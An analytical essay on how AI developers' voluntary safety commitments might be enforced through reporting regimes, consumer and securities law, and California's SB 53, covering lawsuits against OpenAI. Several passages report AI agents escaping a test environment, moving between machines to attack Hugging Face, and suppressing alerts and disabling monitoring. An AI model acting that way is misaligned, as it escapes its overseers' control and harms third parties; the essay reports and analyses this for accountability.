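| Record | Comparable numbers | Regular filing | Local readers | Known final date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, in pounds | Yearly, by law | Yes | No target, but a report is due every year | Reported emissions fell by about 40% |
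| Climate targets for 2020 | Partly | Voluntary, and companies could stop | Few | Yes | 31% dropped without an outcome |
| SBTi commitments | Yes, once validated | One submission | Few | Yes, 24 months | 41% of one group missed the deadline |
| Responsible Care | No | Yearly, to the association | Few | No | Members improved no faster |
| AI safety commitments | Rarely | Mostly when a company releases a model | No | At Seoul only | Mixed |

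Regular compulsory filing seems to matter most. The climate targets had a final date and fairly comparable numbers, but companies could stop reporting, and someone had to notice that they had. A company that misses a required report to the inventory breaks the law.

A final date is still useful if it comes soon enough. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) note that earlier climate pledges typically ran to 2025 or 2030, whereas net-zero targets stretch over several decades. Most of the executives who set them will have retired before anyone can check whether the targets were met. The Seoul deadline, by contrast, came only nine months after the commitments were made.

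AI companies rarely publish comparable numbers. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, but no other company had promised to meet the same limit, so readers can't use it to rank developers the way journalists can rank factories. Companies also tend to publish system cards when they release models, rather than at regular intervals. Anthropic has promised Risk Reports on a schedule closer to the inventory's, but it can change that promise.

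For AI registries, the hardest thing to find is an equivalent of a pollution register's local readers. A family living beside a chemical plant knows which company's figures to look up, but a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere, and they would have little warning of which model it would be. Business customers might fill the neighbours' role if they bore some of the risk, for example because a model with access to their systems could damage those systems.

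Governments could more easily set which figures developers report and when. They could ask every developer for the same few figures each January, such as its results on a common set of safety tests and the number of times its models broke out of a test environment. Some developers would presumably report these figures as optimistically as some plants reported their emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton could detect the plants' optimistic reporting in the inventory because the EPA had its own air monitors. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which does not always get access to a model before its release.

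## When consumer and securities law can enforce a voluntary promise

No statute required companies to make the White House or Seoul commitments, though one does require chemical plants to report their emissions. But older laws against misleading customers and investors apply to nearly every company that does business in the United States, and a voluntary promise can have legal consequences under them. Usually the company must have misled somebody, not just broken its promise.

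### Why a public promise is seldom a contract

The White House commitments would be hard to enforce by suing for breach of contract. In American and English law, a contract requires an offer that someone accepts, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in return. All three are doubtful here, because the companies addressed the public at large, a judge would struggle to decide whether a company had given research enough priority, and the government promised the companies nothing in exchange.

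A public announcement can occasionally become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English firm had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. Louisa Carlill did, and won the £100. The advertisement told readers exactly what to do and what they would get for it, whereas a company that promises to test its models doesn't ask readers to do anything.

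Paying customers may not be able to enforce a published policy either. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' booking data to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website, and in 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' claims. The judge held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the privacy policy. A large customer can avoid this problem by writing a particular version of a developer's safety framework into its purchase agreement. A dated copy would then show what the developer had agreed to.

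Promissory estoppel lets courts enforce some promises for which nobody gave anything in return. The promise must be clear, and the company must have had reason to expect that someone would act on it. That person must have reasonably acted on it and been harmed as a result, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman had asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. A Yahoo executive told her by phone that the company would take care of it, but the profiles stayed up for about two months. A federal appeals court let her pursue the claim, but said that a general monitoring policy would not have been enough and that a company can avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

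A bank might have a claim if a developer had promised it 30 days' notice before weakening a model's safeguards, and the bank lost money because the developer gave no notice. Someone who only felt reassured by the Seoul commitments would not have a claim, because they did nothing in reliance on those commitments.

### Broken promises and false statements

Consumer and securities law are mainly useful here because they prohibit deception. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, because courts treat a person's intentions as a fact that can be misrepresented. Breaking the promise does not prove deception by itself, since the company may have meant it at the time. Californian courts want further evidence, such as an internal message showing that managers had already decided to ignore the rule. xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 eight days after publishing the 50 per cent limit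 that the model exceeded. The short gap is suspicious, but a disorganised company could break a sincere promise just as quickly.

A statement can also become false while it is still posted. Suppose a developer posts "we monitor all our tests" on its website, stops monitoring in May, and leaves the page up until August. The claim was true at first, but a customer who signs up in June reads something false. A copy of the page from June is then more useful than one from the day of publication. Unlike a list of publication dates, an archive that keeps checking the page can supply that copy.

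For the same reason, a company takes much less legal risk by openly withdrawing a promise than by quietly ignoring it. After 24 February 2026, a customer could hardly claim that Anthropic's policy had misled them into expecting an unconditional pause.

### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement from 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, treats a practice as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

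- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money, and it usually presumes that express claims are material. Private individuals cannot sue under section 5. But states have their own consumer protection laws, which their attorneys general enforce, and some of these laws also let customers sue.

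Ambiguous wording protects a company less under consumer law than under contract law. If reasonable customers could read a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the company responsible for the false one. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of skipping safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but also called its wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Calling the wording ambiguous would be a weak answer to a consumer regulator, but the regulator would still have to show that ordinary customers, and not only safety researchers, would have read the framework as the critics did.

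Materiality is often the harder condition for AI commitments. For Grok Code Fast 1, dated copies of two xAI documents would establish the limit and the model's score of 71.9 per cent. But a regulator would also have to argue that programmers choosing a coding tool care how often the model gives dishonest answers under pressure. xAI could reply that it had published the score.

### Privacy policies as a precedent

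The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. In the 1990s, no general federal law required American websites to have a privacy policy, but many published one. GeoCities, which hosted members' home pages, told people who registered that it would not disclose certain details, such as their income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that the company had passed these details to outside marketers. GeoCities settled in 1998 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC made the order final in February 1999. The company paid no penalty, but the order prohibited it from misrepresenting how it used personal information.

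The FTC treated the promise in GeoCities' privacy policy as a description of what the company did with its members' data, not as a contract with each member, and alleged that the description was untrue. A company could have avoided such a charge by publishing no policy, just as an AI developer can avoid one by making no promises.

In 2002 the FTC accused Microsoft of overstating the security of its Passport sign-in service, although no breach had come to light. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. Gateway had rented out customers' data after promising not to, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The FTC called the retroactive change unfair and made the company give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. An AI developer might face a similar argument if it weakened its safeguards after customers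 had paid for a year in advance. But those customers could stop using the model, while Gateway's customers could not take their data back.

Facebook's case shows how slowly this kind of enforcement can work. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could limit their information to friends while letting their friends' apps collect it. Facebook accepted an order, which became final in 2012 and prohibited further misrepresentations about privacy. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, submit to an outside assessor and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. The White House Accord of 2026 calls for a similar committee and auditor, but Facebook faced further penalties if it did not comply.

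The FTC could impose the $5 billion penalty because Facebook was already under an order. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. An AI company that misdescribed its safety practices for the first time might therefore face only an order not to do it again.

State law can be harsher on a first offence. In May 2026 California sued the genetic-testing company 23andMe over a breach that exposed the data of nearly 7 million users (Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026)). The company had publicly promoted its commitment to privacy and security. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*, the state alleges that while 23andMe was negotiating with the hacker and paying a ransom,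 it kept assuring customers that it had suffered no security incident. If that is true, the assurances were false when the company made them, regardless of what it intended to do later.

Privacy promises are easier to enforce than most AI commitments because the person who reads the promise is also the person it protects. GeoCities, for example, misled the same members whose data it sold. A promise to contain dangerous models mostly protects people who may never have bought anything from the developer or read anything it published.

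### Nike's letters about its factories

AI companies often make promises in blog posts and interviews rather than in ordinary advertising. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much of what a company says about public affairs, but it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. The California Supreme Court considered the boundary between these two kinds of speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

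Critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes, and Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued on the public's behalf, alleging that these statements were false. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers.

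On that reasoning, an AI developer's factual description of how it isolates its test models would probably count as commercial speech in California, but its chief executive's opinions about the future of humanity probably would not. The courts never established whether Nike had told the truth. The US Supreme Court took up Kasky's case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, which went to a labour-monitoring group. Someone in Kasky's position could not bring the same case today, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

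### Misleading investors

Investors suing under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, have to prove more than the FTC does. They must show that a company knowingly or with serious recklessness made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that they relied on the statement in buying or selling shares, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue, and does not have to prove reliance or loss.

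In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), general statements failed this test. Cigna, a health insurer, had written in its code of ethics about acting with integrity, and told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with government health-care rules. Regulators later found serious violations and suspended enrolment in some of its plans, and its shares fell. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' claim, calling it "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The court considered the statements puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

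The same court had ruled the other way in a 2014 case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour environmental teams without disclosing a serious pollution problem. An investor could reasonably take those details to mean that the system was working.

AI companies publish both vague aspirations and specific factual claims. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". Courts are unlikely to let an investor sue over that sentence. A claim that people watch every test around the clock would be much riskier. Securities law therefore gives companies another reason to be vague. When xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with an "overall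 judgment", it also made a broken promise harder for future plaintiffs to prove.

Companies have further protection when they state opinions or talk about the future. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, a sincere opinion that turns out wrong is generally not a false statement. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, so "we believe our model is safe" could be a problem for a developer that had not tested the model. Listed companies also have a statutory defence for forward-looking statements accompanied by meaningful warnings. The defence covers many promises, but not false claims about present practice. The SEC acted on such claims in March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not.

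Investors can find it difficult to prove a loss when a company is growing quickly. Suppose its shares trade at $100, of which $4 comes from a false claim that it has finished its safety tests. If the truth emerges and the price falls to $96, investors who bought at $100 can point to a $4 loss. If the company announces record sales the same day and the price rises to $103, they have to prove that it would have reached $107 had the truth not emerged. Investors in a company whose shares do not trade publicly also have to show that they relied on the false statement themselves, whereas buyers in an open market can usually invoke a presumption that the price reflected the company's public statements.

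A dated copy, provided the court admits it, does a different amount of work in each kind of case.

| Route | Who can sue | What a dated copy proves | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | The terms, if the contract refers to that version | That both sides agreed and gave something, and that the company broke the terms |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who acted on the promise | The wording, and that it came before they acted | That they knew of the promise, reasonably acted on it and suffered a loss |
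| Consumer deception | The FTC, state attorneys general and some customers | What customers could read on a given day | That it was untrue or misleading that day and mattered to customers |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the SEC | What investors could read before they traded | Falsity and usually the company's state of mind, and for investors also reliance and loss |

### California's complaint against OpenAI

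On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has ruled on the allegations.

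KQED reported that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in a service they could reach from their test environment, then moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that this was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that, by its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

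The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to prevent models from breaking out. He calls these assurances misleading to customers and the public. Under this law, the state has to prove only that they were likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI knew they were untrue.

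Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. One of these is the Preparedness Framework's requirement for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. The breach would matter mainly as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were untrue, because the Unfair Competition Law does not make it illegal for a company to break its own policy. If OpenAI told customers that it had robust monitoring while knowing it had not built the monitoring its framework required, the framework would help the state prove deception.

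The dispute may depend on what "constant oversight" means. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to the models themselves. A developer could honestly describe software that never switches off as constant oversight, while a customer might imagine people watching. The monitoring may also have been easy to defeat. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). This finding is damaging, but the state still has to connect it to what OpenAI was telling customers at the time of the tests.

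Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company itself reported these cases, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

Better evidence would have to come from OpenAI's records. In August, fifteen other state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". He says he received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and its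 employees to answer questions under oath, which the private organisations that grade AI companies cannot do.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the danger it poses to companies, government bodies and anyone who goes online. This claim does not depend on any promise, and neither does the part of the first claim that objects, under the Unfair Competition Law, to agents entering other people's systems without permission. California could therefore win without the court deciding whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and the case would then show little about whether voluntary commitments can be enforced.

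California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The order would legally require OpenAI to do roughly what it had said it was already doing. The state also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

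The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts can also count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If the court found that OpenAI's assurances had misled 100,000 Californians and counted one violation per person for each defendant, the maximum would be $500 million.

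OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other companies' difficulties might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, or that California should regulate the industry instead of suing one developer, but they do not help it show that its own statements about oversight were accurate. The reports may help the state, since Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it.

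About a week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his newsletter. The article mentioned no ruling and no court response from OpenAI.

### Florida's complaint about ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's safety for its users. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It also names Sam Altman personally. Reuters reported that eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

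Florida's consumer protection claim is closer to the privacy cases than California's is, because the people OpenAI allegedly misled are also the people its product allegedly harmed. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. A parent might well rely on such a claim when deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot, so it is probably material. Other statements it cites are much vaguer. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" looks like the language in Cigna's code of ethics, and Altman's comparison of a model to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like ordinary sales talk.

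Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing an international study that found errors in about 45 per cent of chatbots' answers about the news. The study covered several chatbots, so it does not give ChatGPT's own error rate. Errors about the news are also weak evidence of how reliable ChatGPT is for farming and car repairs, which appear in OpenAI's advertisements.

Florida's lawyers also had to state how they knew what they were alleging. They plead OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have yet to prove it. They could take the representation from published texts, but they still need evidence of what OpenAI knew and did.

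Florida's lawyers cite many of OpenAI's pages as "last accessed June 1, 2026", the day they filed the complaint. These citations record what the pages said that day, but not what a user read when signing up two years earlier. The lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI has already changed its description of ChatGPT's memory feature, where it used to promise to make the product "more helpful as you chat". If OpenAI disputes the older wording, Florida will need an earlier copy of the page.

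### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI made another set of promises in 2025, when it reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had told its board that the plan was "subject to review", because the nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California (Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*). OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that October, and he did not oppose the reorganisation.

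Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, this agreement has a signed text and a named counterparty, and OpenAI got something it wanted in return. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes it as binding. Besides requiring directors to put OpenAI's mission first on safety questions, the agreement provides for a safety and security committee that reviews the company's models. The committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own release criteria.

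Bonta can enforce the agreement without proving that OpenAI deceived a customer or persuading a judge that vague words amounted to a promise, although he would still have to show a breach. But the agreement mainly specifies who makes safety decisions and what they must consider, with fewer terms on what they must decide. The committee could have reviewed every model as the agreement requires while agents escaped from a badly isolated test environment. This may be why Bonta's two claims against OpenAI rest on general law rather than the agreement he signed.

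The agreement also depended on OpenAI's restructuring of a charity. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general to do this, which gave them leverage that they do not have over Google, Meta or xAI. Because OpenAI made the promises to the state, a customer or a company such as Hugging Face probably could not sue to enforce them if Bonta chose not to.

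## Laws that bind AI developers to their own published frameworks

A state can also make a developer's published safety rules enforceable by statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a developer breaks its own rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that anyone was misled. But the developer sets the rules and can change them.

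The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore made the existing practice compulsory instead of writing its own safety standards. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

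### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original model and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered. Only "large" frontier developers need a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

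The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

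- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- reducing the risks that those tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
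- making sure that staff follow the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

This list of topics sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer must have thresholds, for example, but it chooses how high to set them. It could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In April 2025 OpenAI left an important change out of its list of revisions, and doing the same today would arguably break the law. But SB 53 does not require advance notice or a good justification, or limit how far a developer can weaken its framework. For example, California could enforce xAI's 50 per cent limit on dishonesty only from January 2026 until the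 end of June, when xAI dropped it from its rules on loss of control.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It can put these in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An outside archive may therefore hold only part of the text that binds the company.

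The law also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. No such exception applies to breaking the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still owe a penalty.

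SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The attorney general can also receive evidence that the public never sees, because the law protects employees who manage critical risks if they report violations to that office. In Bovens's terms, SB 53 makes the attorney general the forum, a role that the Seoul and White House texts gave to nobody. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement does not face it.

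### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had clarified this "ambiguous" wording in the safety report it released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

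The two readings lead to different results only for a model that has High cyber capability but lacks this autonomy.

| | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI's reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

Therefore, if the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke its framework unless it is right about both the wording and the model.

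OpenAI's reading of the wording fits the purpose of the safeguards, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do serious harm by deceiving its developers. But OpenAI explained the condition in a report on the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, lists Encode among the bill's sponsors, so he is not a neutral reader. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

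It is also uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's result, though leading a benchmark does not prove that a model can operate independently for as long as OpenAI had in mind in its framework.

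A court would also have to decide which side's reading of unclear wording to accept. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the critics. But they are reluctant to punish someone under a rule that did not give fair notice of what it required, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 does not address the unusual case in which the company facing the penalty wrote the unclear rule.

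Even if OpenAI's condition was new, the company could have added it to the framework before the release and published a justification within 30 days. The critics would then have had no breach to allege, although the model would have had the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice, change it as needed and be honest about it.

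### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a "risk tier" from one to three in each. The safeguards required depend on the tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards do not mention the tiers and have no sections on the four categories. The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year became public on 14 September.

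OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said that the newer Frontier Governance Framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". On this reading, the newer document is mainly a guide for regulators, and OpenAI does its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. It published such assessments for GPT-5.6 and Astra, and rated Astra's cyber capability Critical.

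This defence is stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | Part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk? | Covered by the Preparedness Framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes, for attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, at least for chemical and biological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Not by itself | Not since April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion |
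| Loss of control | Yes | No, according to The Midas Project |

A judge might accept Astra's Critical rating as equivalent to a cyber tier, since the public learns roughly the same thing from it. OpenAI could argue that its promise on harmful manipulation went beyond the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Neither argument applies to loss of control, which the law covers and OpenAI promised to assess. The July attack on Hugging Face had just made that risk a practical concern.

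OpenAI could also say that it assigned the tiers privately, because a promise to assign a tier is not necessarily a promise to publish it. But SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic risk assessment it conducts under its framework, and a loss-of-control tier would be such a result. OpenAI could have redacted the tier for security reasons, but it would then normally have had to describe the redaction. OpenAI therefore probably either failed to publish a required result or broke its framework by not assigning the tier.

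The September allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a system card contains tiers without measuring the model's autonomy. Dated copies would matter because the law requires the summaries to appear no later than the model. If OpenAI added the tiers to its system cards in December, an archived copy from the release date would still show that they were missing.

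The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each of the four categories separately. Neither sum would deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the damage to its reputation from an official finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

### Whether California has enforced the law

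As of mid-November 2026, California does not appear to have brought any action under SB 53. After the February allegation, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack and monitoring more broadly whether the industry complied with California law.

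The California Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not include a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the same two grounds. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes. However, the Los Angeles Times reports that the Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, neither of which requires a breach of SB 53.

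*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most incidents count only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. One could argue that OpenAI's agents did this, but the state would have to prove every part of it.

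The Unfair Competition Law may also lead to larger penalties. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and a misleading statement can reach far more than 400 people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general does not have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk. These are plausible reasons for leaving SB 53 out, although Bonta has not said they were his.

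Bonta's office may need more time and expertise. Hirst and Hossain note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new laws. The office would need people who can evaluate tests like OpenAI's proxies for autonomy to decide whether they were good enough.

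Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but others might be able to use the law indirectly. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not understand. Its title does not cite SB 53. Californian courts have allowed suits under the Unfair Competition Law over breaches of statutes that private parties could not enforce directly, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. But the plaintiffs would need to show they had lost money or property, and a judge might decide that the Legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the frameworks.

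### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI also rely on frameworks that developers write themselves. They differ from SB 53 in how much they prescribe, who checks the developer's work and how easily the developer can weaken its own rules.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed that June would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this prohibition and largely follows California's approach of listing the subjects a framework must cover. California's bill was also weakened before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

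The EU's code of practice prescribes more content. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks and also uses tiers, although California's law did not require tiers. These similarities suggest that OpenAI wrote the framework with the EU code in mind. If so, the code's minimum requirements led OpenAI to include a promise about loss of control in a document that California can enforce.

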